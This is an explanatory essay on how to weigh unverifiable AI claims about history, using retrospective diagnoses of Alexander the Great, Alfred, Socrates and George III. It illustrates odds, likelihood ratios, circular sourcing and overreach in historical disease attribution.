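# Checking AI claims about the past when the truth can never be known

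## Which claims about the past can never be checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions that historians and doctors have argued over for generations, such as what illness a ruler died of, who sat for an unlabelled portrait, or what was written on the broken part of an inscription. Archives can confirm some of these answers. For many others, no surviving document, object or human remains could show whether the answer is right, but an overseer, the person or body that accepts, qualifies or rejects an AI output, must still decide whether a museum label or textbook may repeat it. The overseer then has to judge the support for a claim without ever learning whether it was true.

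One example is the cause of Alexander the Great's death. He died in Babylon in June 323 BC, aged 32, after less than two weeks of fever and abdominal pain. *Historical Perspective and Medical Maladies of Alexander the Great* (Mishra, Mengestab and Khosa, 2022) reviews the competing theories and still calls the exact cause a mystery. In June 2025, Zhou, Chiang and colleagues gave OpenAI's ChatGPT a list of his reported symptoms and several candidate causes, and asked which was the most likely (*Decoding Alexander the Great's gastrointestinal cause of death using artificial wisdom*, 2025). ChatGPT answered typhoid fever complicated by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and paralysis spreads through the body.

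Two doctors on the team checked the 24 sources ChatGPT had cited. They could not access 13% of them, and 8% did not support the use ChatGPT had made of them. One cited author had blamed a different bacterium, *Campylobacter jejuni*, for the paralysis, and the doctors came to prefer that explanation. These faults weaken ChatGPT's argument but do not show that its answer is wrong, since it could have cited badly and still named the right disease. The doctors' preferred explanation is no easier to test. A blood culture would settle the question, and bacterial DNA from the body might, but nobody has either. Current models are far stronger than the one the team used, but they have the same ancient texts to work from, and the fullest of those date from about four centuries after the death.

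### Unchecked, still testable, unverifiable

Claims that look equally uncertain can differ greatly in what it would take to settle them. Some are merely unchecked, because the evidence exists but no one has taken the time to go through it. In November 2026 the Canadian historian Mark Humphries used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to find out who had drawn an anonymous sketchbook of 1808, now at Yale. *A történetírás jövőjét is kétségessé teheti a mesterséges intelligencia*, in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor (2026), reports that the model followed a footnote in a 2014 dissertation to the archived diaries of a Viscount Chabot, and that Humphries then confirmed the attribution from archival sources. According to *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾*, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), he said afterwards that people could have done the same search by checking hundreds of names one by one.

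Other claims are still testable, meaning that nobody can settle them today but evidence that could settle them exists or might plausibly turn up. The claim that Beethoven had hepatitis B was one of these until laboratories tested authenticated locks of his hair. According to Múlt-kor's *Ólomterhelést és hepatitis B fertőzést mutattak ki Beethovennél* (2026), the tests found the infection and heavy exposure to lead, but the exact cause of his death in 1827 remains open. Claims about the same patient can therefore belong to different classes, so an overseer has to classify each one separately. Sometimes the evidence may well exist, but there are ethical objections to testing it. *Retrospective diagnosis of a famous historical figure* (Muramoto, 2014) cites the debate over a proposal to exhume Chopin's heart and test it for cystic fibrosis.

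An unverifiable claim is one that no surviving or obtainable evidence could settle. The medical historian Edge (2018) discusses the nurse Gillian Craig's 1991 diagnosis of Alfred the Great, the ninth-century king of Wessex. Craig concluded that he had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and her conclusion rests on two texts. Alfred's biographer Asser recorded a sudden severe pain but not its location, and a medical compendium of the time lists remedies sent to the king for constipation, diarrhoea and pain in the spleen. Alfred's remains have not survived, and even a skeleton would reveal nothing about his bowels.

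New techniques can make untestable claims about the past testable. Researchers used DNA from plague pits, for example, to identify the bacterium behind the Black Death. More recently, a French team under the anthropologist Philippe Charlier analysed the proteins in sixteen samples from six eighteenth-century garments. From traces of blood, they inferred that Marie Antoinette probably had advanced cancer before her execution in 1793, according to Múlt-kor's *Ruhák fehérjevizsgálatával azonosították Marie Antoinette királyné súlyos betegségét* (2026). AI can also be such a technique. It is helping scholars read the fragile scrolls of Herculaneum, as The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes, which makes claims about the scrolls' contents easier to test.

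Claims about how Alexander died could also become checkable. On 24 November 2026 Egypt's antiquities ministry announced that a Greek mission had uncovered the foundations of a monumental building in Alexandria's ancient royal quarter. The excavator connects them with the complex that held Alexander's tomb. *Ο τάφος του Μεγάλου Αλεξάνδρου, το μεγαλύτερο αρχαιολογικό θρίλερ* (Ανέστη, 2026) reports that an Egyptian committee considers a funerary use possible and has asked for more research, and that by 4 December nobody had announced an inscription, a sarcophagus or human remains. Even a body might settle only part of the question, because it could carry bacterial DNA, but Guillain-Barré syndrome damages nerves and leaves no mark on bone. Checkable claims can also become uncheckable. In 30 BC, as Ανέστη recounts from Suetonius, the future emperor Augustus had the corpse brought out to honour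 it with flowers, but it is now missing. Because evidence can be found or lost, a verdict of "unverifiable" is worth dating.

### Ground truth

An unverifiable claim lacks ground truth, meaning a correct answer that someone has established independently of the system being judged. AI evaluation ordinarily depends on ground truth, because testers compare a model's answers with a key and report the share it got right. Researchers working with the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, scored several older language models on world history in this way and found that OpenAI's did better on Latin America and the Caribbean than on Sub-Saharan Africa. Without a key, testers cannot count the correct answers. A key written by another language model does not help much, because the score would then measure only how far the two models agree.

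In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) lists what makes a historical problem suitable for AI, and he puts the most stress on whether a solution can "be clearly proven or disproven". He is probably right about where the models do best, which also means that the well-known successes are a skewed sample. They include the sketchbook and a coded letter of 1809 from the Napoleonic Wars, which Carter Church solved with GPT-6 Astra in six hours, according to The Straits Times. People could check both results. A wrong cipher key, for example, normally produces gibberish. A wrong diagnosis of Alexander is harder to detect because it reads as smoothly as a right one.

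### Four meanings of retrospective diagnosis

Retrospective diagnosis means naming the illness of someone who died long ago, usually from texts, images or remains. Historians of medicine have long disputed whether anyone should do it. Part of the confusion comes from the term, which Muramoto says is used in four ways.

In clinical medicine, the term covers any diagnosis that a doctor makes with hindsight, typically after an autopsy or a late test result. Ground truth, or something near it, is often available in these cases. In psychiatry, the term means diagnosing a mental disorder from a person's writings. German psychiatrists introduced this practice, whose older name is pathography, more than a century ago. The term can also mean diagnosing a famous individual from biographies, documents and works of art, as with Alexander and Alfred. Historians of medicine and palaeopathologists, who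 study disease in ancient remains, use it for identifying which disease struck a whole population at some time and place.

These uses overlap. *Epilepsy and the "dark" literature of the Greek novelist Demosthenes Voutyras*, for instance, diagnoses a known individual by drawing on his fiction, and acknowledges the objection that nobody can verify such a diagnosis scientifically. But the differences matter more to an overseer. *Making Modern Migraine Medieval* (2014) treats retrospective diagnosis as a spectrum whose ends have little in common. At one end, laboratories look for pathogens in archaeological remains. DNA from a burial pit can show which bacterium was present, but that doesn't make it any more credible to diagnose a king from a chronicle. The medical historian Axel Karenberg, in a passage Muramoto quotes, wrote about diagnoses of famous individuals, including Alexander, that "it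 is impossible to falsify or verify a hypothesis of this kind", since the final proof is usually missing.

### How AI systems make these claims

Most of the claims an overseer will meet come from a language model answering a question. The model predicts likely continuations of text, using patterns from an enormous body of mostly recent writing. When asked for a cause of death, it writes an argument that is equally fluent whether the evidence is plentiful or scarce. Telling it to think like a person of the period helps little. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting alone produced convincing period writing. The paper also considered GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, but left open how far models of that kind can match the reasoning of modern ones.

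A classifier instead assigns each text one label from a fixed list, usually after training on examples that people have labelled by hand. Researchers use classifiers to sort thousands of old documents by topic, tone or cause of death, and a general language model can do the same job. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's labels for emotion and irony in seventeenth-century English paragraphs with labels its authors had assigned. Average accuracy across six emotions was 0.94. The F1 score, which falls both when a model misses real cases and when it reports false ones, was only 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony. Accuracy can be much higher than F1 when a label is rare. If ten paragraphs in a hundred are ironic, a model that never detects irony is still 90% accurate. The labels used as the answer key were also a modern reading of how dead writers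 meant their words, which is a reasonable standard but not ground truth in the way an autopsy is.

Many claims about portraits come from image-matching systems. Such a system turns each picture into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. If it compares a portrait of an unknown sitter with an authenticated portrait of a queen, the resulting score measures how similar the pictures are, not the probability that the same woman sat for both.

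### Odds and likelihood ratios

A paragraph of argument, a label and a similarity score are all evidence of a sort, and an overseer needs a rule for how far each should shift belief. Muramoto argues that diagnosis has always been a probabilistic judgement of this kind, and that the rule is Bayes' theorem. Its handiest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim against a stated rival before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

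Muramoto's hypothetical case illustrates this. A famous painter in his fifties begins to leave the left side of his canvases vague. Art historians see a change of style, but a clinician suspects damage to the right half of the brain, which can make people ignore whatever is on their left. Suppose the odds of brain damage start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Then someone finds his wife's diary, in which she wrote that he overlooked the food on the left of his tray. Suppose she would be six times as likely to write this if his brain was damaged than if he had only changed his style. Multiplying the starting odds by six gives posterior odds of 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

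Counting painters gives the same result. Suppose there are fifty such painters, ten with brain damage and forty without, and the remark appears in the diaries of six with brain damage and four without. Then ten painters have diaries containing the remark, and six of them have brain damage.

The rule holds for odds, not probabilities, although Muramoto uses the word "probability" in stating it. Multiplying a probability of 20% by six would give 120%, which is impossible. A likelihood ratio also compares the claim with a particular rival, so the 60% is right only if brain damage and a change of style are the only possible explanations.

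How strongly evidence supports an explanation can depend on which rival explanation it is compared with. Marr and Calisher (2003), in *Alexander the Great and West Nile Virus Encephalitis*, proposed that Alexander died of West Nile virus, which also kills birds, and cited ancient reports of ravens falling from the sky near Babylon. A 2004 reply under the same title argued for typhoid and dismissed the ravens as a misleading clue. The ravens were one of a series of reported omens, which included sacrificed birds whose livers lacked a lobe and a tame animal that kicked the royal lion to death. If ancient writers surrounded a king's death with omens whatever he died of, reports of falling ravens are about as probable under typhoid as under West Nile virus. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the reports barely change the odds between the two diagnoses.

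### Presentism, circular evidence and overreach

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its claims are true. If a system is well calibrated, about 60% of the claims it makes with 60% confidence are true.

Nobody can do that count for unverifiable claims, but an overseer can still look for faults in the reasoning behind them. Three faults recur often.

Presentism is reading the past through concepts, knowledge or values that belong to the present. In January 1604 the medical practitioner Richard Napier recorded that one Robert Higgens had got "gonorrhoea" by leaping over a hedge. Edge explains that the word then meant a genital discharge of any cause, so a classifier that files Higgens under the modern sexually transmitted infection misreads the record. Presentism can also affect the prior odds. The doctors who reviewed ChatGPT's answer on Alexander preferred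 *Campylobacter* partly because it commonly triggers Guillain-Barré syndrome today, whereas they found only eleven case reports linking the syndrome to typhoid. No one knows whether the same proportions held in ancient Babylon.

Circular evidence is support for a claim that comes from the claim itself, or from the same single source as the rest of the support. Zhou and colleagues' prompt included arguments for each candidate cause, and the passage on typhoid already proposed Guillain-Barré syndrome as a complication. When ChatGPT gave that combination as its conclusion, it added no independent support. Repeating a claim in print doesn't add any either. *Artificial wisdom in historical medicine* (Wang, Su and Liu, 2026), a letter about the study, endorsed the *Campylobacter* explanation but added no evidence from 323 BC. The odds rule shows how much double counting can distort a probability.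 If a later biographer copied the remark about the tray from the wife's diary, and someone multiplies by six again for the copy, the odds on brain damage rise from the correct 6 to 4 (60%) to 36 to 4 (90%).

Overreach is stating a claim more specifically or more confidently than its evidence allows. Asser's account, with some allowance for his wish to make his king look saintly, supports the claim that Alfred suffered for years from a painful illness his physicians could not explain. Craig's diagnosis of Crohn's disease goes well beyond that. It might be correct, but Craig could not have known that from the two texts.

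## Deciding what kind of claim the evidence allows

Craig claimed more about Alfred than the evidence allowed, but historians and doctors disagree about how much it did allow. Some historians think a ninth-century king should not be given any modern diagnosis, while many doctors see no harm in one. The ontological objection to such a diagnosis is that the disease may not have existed in the past, or not in the same form. The epistemic objection is that even if the disease did exist, nobody may be able to establish that a particular dead person had it.

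Each objection needs different evidence. DNA from plague pits answers the ontological objection for plague, but a language model is addressing the wrong objection if it cites that DNA as proof of what killed a particular bishop in 1349.

### Did the disease exist then?

Leven (2004), in *At times these ancient facts seem to lie before me*, discusses cases such as the Assyrian king Esarhaddon, to whom modern writers have attributed the autoimmune disease lupus. Human anatomy has barely changed since Esarhaddon's day, but sanitation, climate, microbes and parasites have changed greatly. Leven, as quoted by Muramoto, says the question of whether diseases in ancient texts can be identified with present ones "cannot be answered at all". Someone who insists that phthisis, the Greek name for a wasting illness, was not tuberculosis therefore goes as far beyond the evidence as someone who insists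 that it was.

Muramoto thinks this doubt mixes two possibilities. The Greeks may have had exactly the modern disease but named and understood it differently, in which case the difficulty is epistemic. Or phthisis may have covered several illnesses, some caused by a different bacterium, in which case the disease itself was different.

Wilson (2000), in *On the History of Disease-Concepts*, shows that translating old disease names into modern ones can mislead, even for diseases that everyone agrees are physical. Historians often translate the "great pox" of early modern Europe as syphilis. Until the early nineteenth century, however, doctors counted gonorrhoea among the symptoms of the pox, so the translation may label people who had gonorrhoea as having syphilis. Wilson builds on Ludwik Fleck, who argued in 1935 that there is no such thing as "syphilis as such", only the concept that doctors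 hold at a given time. The examples establish that concepts changed, but they are compatible with a single bacterium having infected people throughout, so they don't show that it is always wrong to apply the modern name to past cases.

Cunningham (2002) goes further in *Identifying Disease in the Past*, arguing that a disease has no identity apart from the steps people use to diagnose it. When his father died in 1987, the symptoms had suggested bowel cancer and a biopsy had found malignant cells. In Cunningham's view, his father died of cancer because the diagnostic steps his doctors had learned at medical school led to that diagnosis. He applies the same rule, that "you die of what your doctor says you die of", to every period. Where there was no doctor, he accepts what the bystanders said, and holds that no later doctor or historian may overrule them.

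The London death lists illustrate Cunningham's point. In 1632 two elderly women in each parish, the searchers, viewed the body, made enquiries and reported a cause to the parish clerk. The causes on the official list included fright, grief, "planet" and "rising of the lights". The searchers attributed over a third of that year's deaths to causes that, according to Cunningham, medicine no longer recognises. They attributed only ten deaths out of more than nine thousand to cancer, whereas in 1999 cancer accounted for a quarter of deaths in England and Wales. Anyone who took the labels at face value would conclude that cancer's share of deaths had grown more than two-hundredfold. Cunningham would also reject a doctor's explanation that the searchers must have missed most internal tumours, because it assumes that the tumours were cancer whether or not anybody had diagnosed them.

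The question "what did he die of?" can be a modern one. *Medical Causes of Death in Preindustrial Europe* (Arrizabalaga, 1999) finds that university-trained doctors before the nineteenth century were much more interested in the causes of illness than in assigning causes of death. Someone who asks an AI system what a medieval king died of may be asking for something the king's physicians never tried to supply.

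Cunningham argues persuasively that a modern diagnosis implies modern procedures, which nobody carried out on the people of 1632. His rule that the recorded cause of death cannot be corrected is harder to accept, and a passage he quotes counts against it. John Graunt, who analysed the London lists in the seventeenth century, suspected that the searchers might report every death from emaciation as consumption after ale and a bribe. So at least one contemporary thought that a recorded cause of death could be wrong by the standards of the time.

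Some positions fall between refusing all modern diagnoses and supplying them freely. In *Problematizing Retrospective Diagnosis in the History of Disease*, Arrizabalaga (2002) accepts that most diseases have a biological reality but warns against trusting old labels. Nineteenth-century doctors used "typhus" for what later medicine separated into plague, yellow fever, typhoid fever and epidemic (louse-borne) typhus. Alfonso Corradi, a historian writing in that century, catalogued some 6,000 epidemics in Italy and labelled about 900 of them *tifo*. He had already translated his sources into the medical language of his day, so anyone who now reads *tifo* as louse-borne typhus is translating them a second time.

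Mitchell (2011), in *Retrospective diagnosis and the use of historical texts for investigating disease*, separates the "social diagnosis" that people made at the time from a modern biological diagnosis, and offers a framework for judging when a text is reliable enough to support a biological one. Mitchell concludes that no text is reliable enough for many past episodes. Muramoto places both Mitchell and Arrizabalaga among those who would allow careful retrospective diagnosis. That is fair to Mitchell, but Arrizabalaga's article mostly gives reasons for distrust.

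The ontological objection therefore has to be answered separately for each disease, and researchers have answered it in the laboratory for some. Muramoto adds that a lack of evidence that a disease persisted is not evidence that it didn't. Human bodies have stayed much the same, which gives some reason to expect that many illnesses have too. This reasoning is unreliable for infections, because microbes can change quickly.

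### Could anyone know who had it?

Even where a disease certainly existed, the epistemic objection to diagnosing it retrospectively remains. Karenberg (2009) argues in *Retrospective diagnosis* that such diagnoses lack final proof and are often mere speculation. He urges medical biographers to work from primary sources and spend less effort on naming diseases. He doesn't want to forbid the practice, and according to Muramoto, he rejects only what he calls its naive form.

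Muramoto replies that a diagnosis is in practice a hypothesis, which a doctor holds with some degree of confidence and revises as the illness develops. In Muramoto's view, the critics wrongly treat it as simply true or false, like a positive or negative laboratory result. A doctor may diagnose a patient who has a cough and a runny nose with "viral syndrome" and not try to identify the virus, since the patient will recover anyway. During an outbreak of a dangerous virus, the same doctor would order a test. How specific a diagnosis needs to be depends on its purpose, so neither of these is the "true" one.

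Muramoto also accepts much of Cunningham's premise. Blood pressure, for instance, varies continuously, and doctors decided where "hypertension" begins. But he argues that if people construct every diagnosis to explain an illness, a modern diagnosis can explain an ancient patient's illness, just as archaeologists study ancient sites with modern tools. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an archaeologist's instruments measure the ancient object itself, while a doctor who diagnoses from a chronicle examines only what someone chose to write down.

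Muramoto's practical proposal is more useful. He recommends that retrospective diagnosis stay syndromic, meaning it should name a pattern of symptoms without naming the underlying cause, unless there is a good reason to be more specific. Doctors can diagnose at several levels, and the levels are not interchangeable. For example, a person can have HIV, the infection, without having AIDS, the clinical condition it may lead to. Laboratory, genetic and pathological diagnoses need tests, as do nearly all diagnoses of a cause, and these tests can't be done on the dead unless remains survive.

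### Testing Muramoto's reply

Muramoto cites a 1975 study by Hampton and colleagues in which doctors correctly diagnosed more than 80% of medical outpatients from their histories alone. He suggests that a biography covering a whole life, with many witnesses, might allow even more accurate diagnoses.

But those patients were alive, and their doctors could ask them questions. If a patient with stomach pain says he has had no fever, his answer is evidence against an infection. If a chronicle mentions no fever, the king may have had none, or the chronicler may not have cared. The outpatients' doctors also knew which illnesses were common among the people they treated, so they started from reasonable prior odds. And the 80% could be calculated only because the doctors later examined and tested their patients and learned which first diagnoses had been right. Nobody can examine or test Alfred, so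 the figure cannot be applied to him.

The same problem affects the numbers in Muramoto's formula. He defines the likelihood ratio as a test's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. A laboratory can measure both rates by testing people known to have the disease and people known not to. No one has measured how often a ninth-century bishop would mention a king's diarrhoea if the king had Crohn's disease. An overseer can still use the formula, but the ratios will be judgements, and someone else may reasonably choose different ones.

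Muramoto concedes that a historical patient seldom supplies new information, so doctors can rarely revise the diagnosis, and revision is what makes clinical diagnosis work. He proposes peer review instead, with doctors checking the medical reasoning and scholars in the relevant field checking the handling of sources. Reviewers can catch a mistranslation or a bad inference, but their agreement adds no facts about the patient.

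The English sweating sickness, an epidemic disease that struck at least five times between 1485 and 1551, is a hard case for deciding whether a plausible diagnosis is enough when nothing could ever refute it. Arrizabalaga lists the causes that later writers proposed, including a poison in the soil, influenza, food poisoning from contaminated cereals, and a hantavirus. In 1999 James Carlson and Peter Hammond argued for the virus that causes Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. One difficulty was that the records contain little about bleeding. Carlson and Hammond answered that frightened physicians had not examined patients thoroughly and that the usual treatment, covering the patient completely in bedclothes, could have hidden the signs. They also thought it unlikely that anyone would detect the virus in remains, because its genetic material decays quickly.

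The likelihood ratio shows how much such an excuse weakens the evidence. Suppose that physicians would normally have recorded bleeding in nine out of ten epidemics of haemorrhagic fever, and never in an epidemic of influenza. Silence about bleeding then has a probability of 10% under haemorrhagic fever and 100% under influenza, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 10 against the fever. Now suppose instead that fear and bedclothes would have kept bleeding out of the records in half of fever epidemics. The ratio becomes 1 to 2, so the silence still counts against the fever, but less strongly.

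If a report of bleeding would have raised the odds on haemorrhagic fever against influenza, the absence of a report must lower them, if only a little, whatever numbers one chooses. Karenberg is right that nothing is likely to settle the matter, but some answers can still be better than others, because evidence can make a diagnosis less probable without refuting it. An overseer should not accept a diagnosis that its proposer, human or machine, would defend equally well whatever the records contained. The overseer can reasonably ask an AI system which surviving or imaginable passage would lower the odds on its answer, and be suspicious if it cannot name one.

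An explanation can rank first and still probably be wrong. *The Plague of Athens* scores 17 diseases against the historian Thucydides' description of the epidemic that killed the Athenian leader Pericles. Typhoid fever fits best, but the article still calls the cause unknown. If typhoid had a probability of 20% and the other 16 diseases 5% each, typhoid would be four times as likely as any other disease on the list, but there would still be an 80% chance that the cause was something else. These figures also assume that the real cause is one of the 17.

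### Socrates and the voice

Muramoto tried out his own rules on Socrates, the philosopher whom the Athenians executed in 399 BC. In the *Apology*, Plato's version of the speech Socrates gave at his trial, Socrates says that since childhood he has heard a voice that turns him away from things he is about to do and never urges him on. In 2006 Muramoto, a neurologist, and the classicist Walter Englert proposed that he had temporal lobe epilepsy. This is a form of epilepsy that can alter what people hear, or how aware they are, without causing convulsions. They relied on four clinical features:

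1. He had brief, sudden episodes of hearing a voice, mostly when he was about to act.
2. At times he became less responsive or stopped moving, and then recovered fully except for some loss of memory.
3. He had longer spells in which he neither moved nor responded.
4. The condition began in childhood and stayed fairly mild into old age.

The ontological objection is weak here. Greek physicians knew convulsive epilepsy as the "sacred disease". Clear ancient accounts of the milder forms are hard to find, but physicians described the warning sensations that precede a convulsion. Neurologists now regard most of these sensations as small seizures. Temporal lobe epilepsy very probably existed in Socrates' Athens, even though nobody recognised it as a disease.

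It is much harder to know whether Socrates had epilepsy, and the answer depends on which explanation epilepsy is compared with. The main medical alternative is schizophrenia. Muramoto points out that the voice Socrates heard was brief and inarticulate, which fits a seizure better, and that someone with schizophrenia from childhood would probably not have stayed in good physical and mental health until seventy. These points favour epilepsy over schizophrenia, perhaps strongly. But a healthy old age is not evidence that he had epilepsy rather than no illness at all.

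Most scholars of ancient philosophy prefer an explanation of that last kind. Some take the voice as a religious experience, as Socrates presented it. Others think he meant his own reason, or a hunch that something was wrong. Muramoto argues that epilepsy better explains why the voice was unpredictable and vague and began in childhood. This is a fair objection to the view that the voice was his reason, since he would then be expected to know why he should not act. It is a weaker objection to a hunch, since hunches are often sudden and vague. The voice also only ever opposed something Socrates was about to do. That is when a person would have a misgiving, whereas seizures would presumably also have come while he was resting or eating.

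Muramoto adds that Socrates' famous strangeness and intense religiosity might reflect Geschwind syndrome, a set of personality traits that some neurologists have linked to temporal lobe epilepsy. *Epilepsy and the "dark" literature of the Greek novelist Demosthenes Voutyras* relies on a similar idea for its own diagnosis, but reports scarce evidence for any specific link and notes that neither the international definition of epilepsy nor the main diagnostic manuals mention such a disorder. Because the syndrome is disputed, it adds almost nothing to Muramoto's case.

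The most serious problem is the reliance on Plato. Socrates wrote nothing, and Muramoto describes the surviving testimony as the personal observations of intelligent friends, though he warns about Plato's admiration for his teacher. *Improving the use of historical written sources in paleopathology* recommends asking who wrote a text, when and why, and the answers here weaken the evidence. The evidence that the voice began in childhood is Plato's version of what Socrates, at seventy, said about his early life. The best-known account of a long trance is in Plato's *Symposium*, where the general Alcibiades describes Socrates standing in thought from one dawn to the next during a military campaign. Plato was an infant at the time or not yet born. Xenophon, another follower of Socrates, says the voice gave positive advice as well as warnings, so the restriction to warnings may be Plato's own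 addition.

Plato also had a motive to describe the voice as he did. The Athenians had condemned Socrates partly for believing in new gods, and a private voice that had been with him since boyhood and only ever held him back makes the charge look absurd. An author defending his teacher might well have written these passages whether Socrates had seizures, hunches or religious experiences, and to that extent the likelihood ratio between those explanations is close to 1. Muramoto calls the four features independent, which may be true of them as symptoms, but the evidence for all four depends heavily on one writer.

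Calling this diagnosis syndromic raises another difficulty. Muramoto says the label requires no brain scan and doesn't imply a particular site of damage, and he would count the more specific "mesial temporal lobe epilepsy with hippocampal sclerosis" as going too far. But "epilepsy" already means that abnormal electrical activity in the brain produced the episodes, which is a claim about cause that contradicts the religious and hunch theories. By his own rule, he should have stopped at "recurrent brief episodes of hearing a voice, with occasional long spells of stillness".

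### Recorded, pattern, cause

An overseer can apply Muramoto's rule more strictly than he did. The overseer first splits any AI claim about the past into three levels: what someone recorded, what pattern the records form, and what caused that pattern. The overseer then checks each level against the evidence and rejects any that the evidence cannot support.

ChatGPT's answer about Alexander, for example, combines all three levels of claim. The first is that ancient writers reported a fever and abdominal pain lasting less than two weeks. The second is that these reports describe an acute feverish illness that ended in death. The third is that the illness was typhoid fever with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which the ancient texts do not establish. The overseer can keep the first two claims and drop the third without having to disprove the diagnosis.

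The same division works outside medicine if the third level is the hidden fact behind the pattern, such as who sat for a portrait or which words are missing from a damaged text.

| Subject | Recorded or surviving | Pattern | Cause or hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Asser reports sudden severe pain; a compendium lists remedies sent to the king | A long, painful illness, perhaps of the gut | Crohn's disease |
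| Socrates | Plato and Xenophon report a sign or voice | Recurrent episodes, some with a voice | Epilepsy, a hunch or a religious experience |
| Unlabelled portrait | A painted face, clothes and jewels | A resemblance to authenticated portraits of a queen | The queen sat for it |
| Broken inscription | The letters still on the stone | The layout and phrasing of a dedication | The exact words that are missing |

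A writer can easily cross from the first two columns into the last without noticing, because many names for patterns include a cause. Even "viral syndrome" attributes the symptoms to a virus. A simple test is whether supporters of every serious rival explanation could accept the description. Someone who believes that Socrates heard a god and someone who believes that he had seizures can agree that he reported repeatedly hearing a voice, but not that he had epilepsy. People who think Alexander died of typhoid and people who think he died of West Nile virus can both accept that he died of an acute feverish illness.

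The first level also needs care. Anyone can check "Plato wrote that Socrates heard a voice" against the text, but "Socrates heard a voice" is an inference from it. Language models often write the second statement when they have evidence only for the first, so the overseer should add the missing author back to the claim before judging anything else.

Physical evidence can identify a cause without relying on symptoms. The tests on Beethoven's hair allow an overseer to accept, at the third level, that he had hepatitis B, but not that it killed him. An AI answer will often present two such claims in one sentence, and the well-supported claim can make the other seem better supported than it is.

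### What is the extra detail for?

When the evidence might barely support a more specific claim, Muramoto would ask what the extra detail is for. Doctors seldom order a test unless the result could change the treatment, and he thinks retrospective diagnosis should follow a similar rule. Several of the diseases that doctors have proposed for Chopin would have caused much the same cough and breathlessness, so choosing between them matters only if it changes how someone understands his music or his life.

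He lists three purposes that could justify a diagnosis. It may help explain a person's work or conduct, show what it was like to live with an illness in that period, or give doctors a record of how a disease progresses over a lifetime. *Retrospective diagnosis*, Poskett's uneasy defence of the practice, quotes authors who had diagnosed Chopin with temporal lobe epilepsy. They doubted that one more diagnosis would help anyone understand his artistic world, but hoped it could separate the man from the legend. Poskett suggests doctors might learn more by diagnosing factory workers and milkmaids, whose illnesses could show how disease affected the lives of different groups.

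For most museum labels and textbooks, the pattern is enough. A visitor who reads that Alexander died after a short illness with fever loses little by not seeing the word "typhoid". Researchers studying the disease tend to need a specific cause most, and a wrong name also does them the most harm. If a historian of epidemics mapped all 900 of Corradi's *tifo* outbreaks as louse-borne typhus, the map would mix several diseases with different causes and ways of spreading. Researchers' need for a specific claim is a good reason to investigate it, but doesn't make it more probable.

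Muramoto also sets ethical conditions for diagnosing the dead, who cannot consent. Publishing a diagnosis may damage a reputation, distress descendants or offend people who revere the person. It may also make living patients wonder how their own doctors would treat their secrets. He would still allow a diagnosis if reviewers from more than one discipline judged that the scholarly reason for it outweighed the possible harm. On that basis, he thinks the Polish government was right to refuse permission to exhume Chopin's heart.

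## Tracing sources and finding circular evidence

An AI answer can cite several books, articles and websites for one conclusion when they all repeat the same original source. To avoid double counting, the overseer lists each piece of evidence behind the claim, traces it to the earliest source anyone can find, and counts all evidence with the same origin as one piece.

Suppose five reports support a diagnosis, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the prior odds are 1 to 10. If the five writers worked independently, the ratios multiply to 243, so the posterior odds are 243 to 10, a probability of about 96%. If four of the writers copied the fifth, the combined ratio stays at 3 and the probability is about 23%. Two independent sources would give 47%, and three would give 73%.

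A copy adds no evidence because the likelihood ratio of a second report has to be calculated given the first. A copyist will repeat an older book's diagnosis whether it is right or wrong, so the second ratio is 1. Many sources are only partly copied. A biographer who copied a chronicle but also spoke to the king's nurse adds whatever the nurse said. It therefore helps to identify what each later source contains that its predecessor lacked.

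### George III and porphyria

In the autumn of 1788, King George III of Britain became agitated and incoherent, and talked for hours without stopping. He recovered early in 1789 but had further attacks, and the one that began in 1810 ended his active reign. In 1941, the psychiatrist Manfred Guttmacher concluded that the king had manic-depressive illness, now called bipolar disorder. In 1966, the psychiatrists Ida Macalpine and Richard Hunter argued that he instead had porphyria, a rare and usually inherited disorder in which toxins build up and can affect the nerves. According to the Georgian Papers Programme's *Significant Interpretations and Depictions of George III’s Mental Health*, they relied on the short, separate episodes and on accounts of discoloured urine.

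The idea spread quickly. Time magazine reported it, and Markham called the work "fascinating" in *King's evil*, a review of their 1969 book. In *What illness did King George III have?*, the medical historian Markel (2023) recalls a genetics professor endorsing the diagnosis in 1982. Alan Bennett's 1991 play presented it to theatre audiences, and the 1994 film named porphyria in text before the closing credits. All this made the diagnosis available to readers, and later to language models, in many more sources, but added no new facts about the king.

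Timothy Peters, a specialist in porphyria, and his colleagues re-examined the doctors' papers and found that Macalpine and Hunter had reported and interpreted the king's symptoms selectively. Peters and other specialists also stressed how rare the disease is. Variegate porphyria, the form Macalpine and Hunter settled on, affects about three people in a million. At that rate, the king's symptoms would have to be over 300,000 times as probable with the disease as without it for the diagnosis to be as likely as not. The Royal College of Physicians' *George’s marvellous medicine* now says that research has established "beyond doubt" that the theory is wrong. That is a little strong without a genetic test, but the case for porphyria is certainly weak.

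Tracing the support for it gives a short list:

| Support offered for porphyria | Where it comes from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Macalpine and Hunter's article and book | The papers of the king's doctors | One interpretation of those papers |
| The play, the film and admiring reviews | Macalpine and Hunter | Nothing |
| Discoloured urine | The king's doctors | A little, since a medicine may explain it |
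| Arsenic in the king's hair | The hair itself | Evidence of arsenic, not of porphyria |
| Porphyria in the king's ancestors | Modern readings of their symptoms | Little, unless the ancestors' diagnoses stand without his |

The blue urine is separate evidence, but the king's doctors gave him extract of gentian, a plant that some writers think could have caused the color. Markel calls the medicine gentian violet, a synthetic dye that chemists first made decades after the king's death. A mistake like that suggests the writer worked from a summary, which is a reason to look for the original source.

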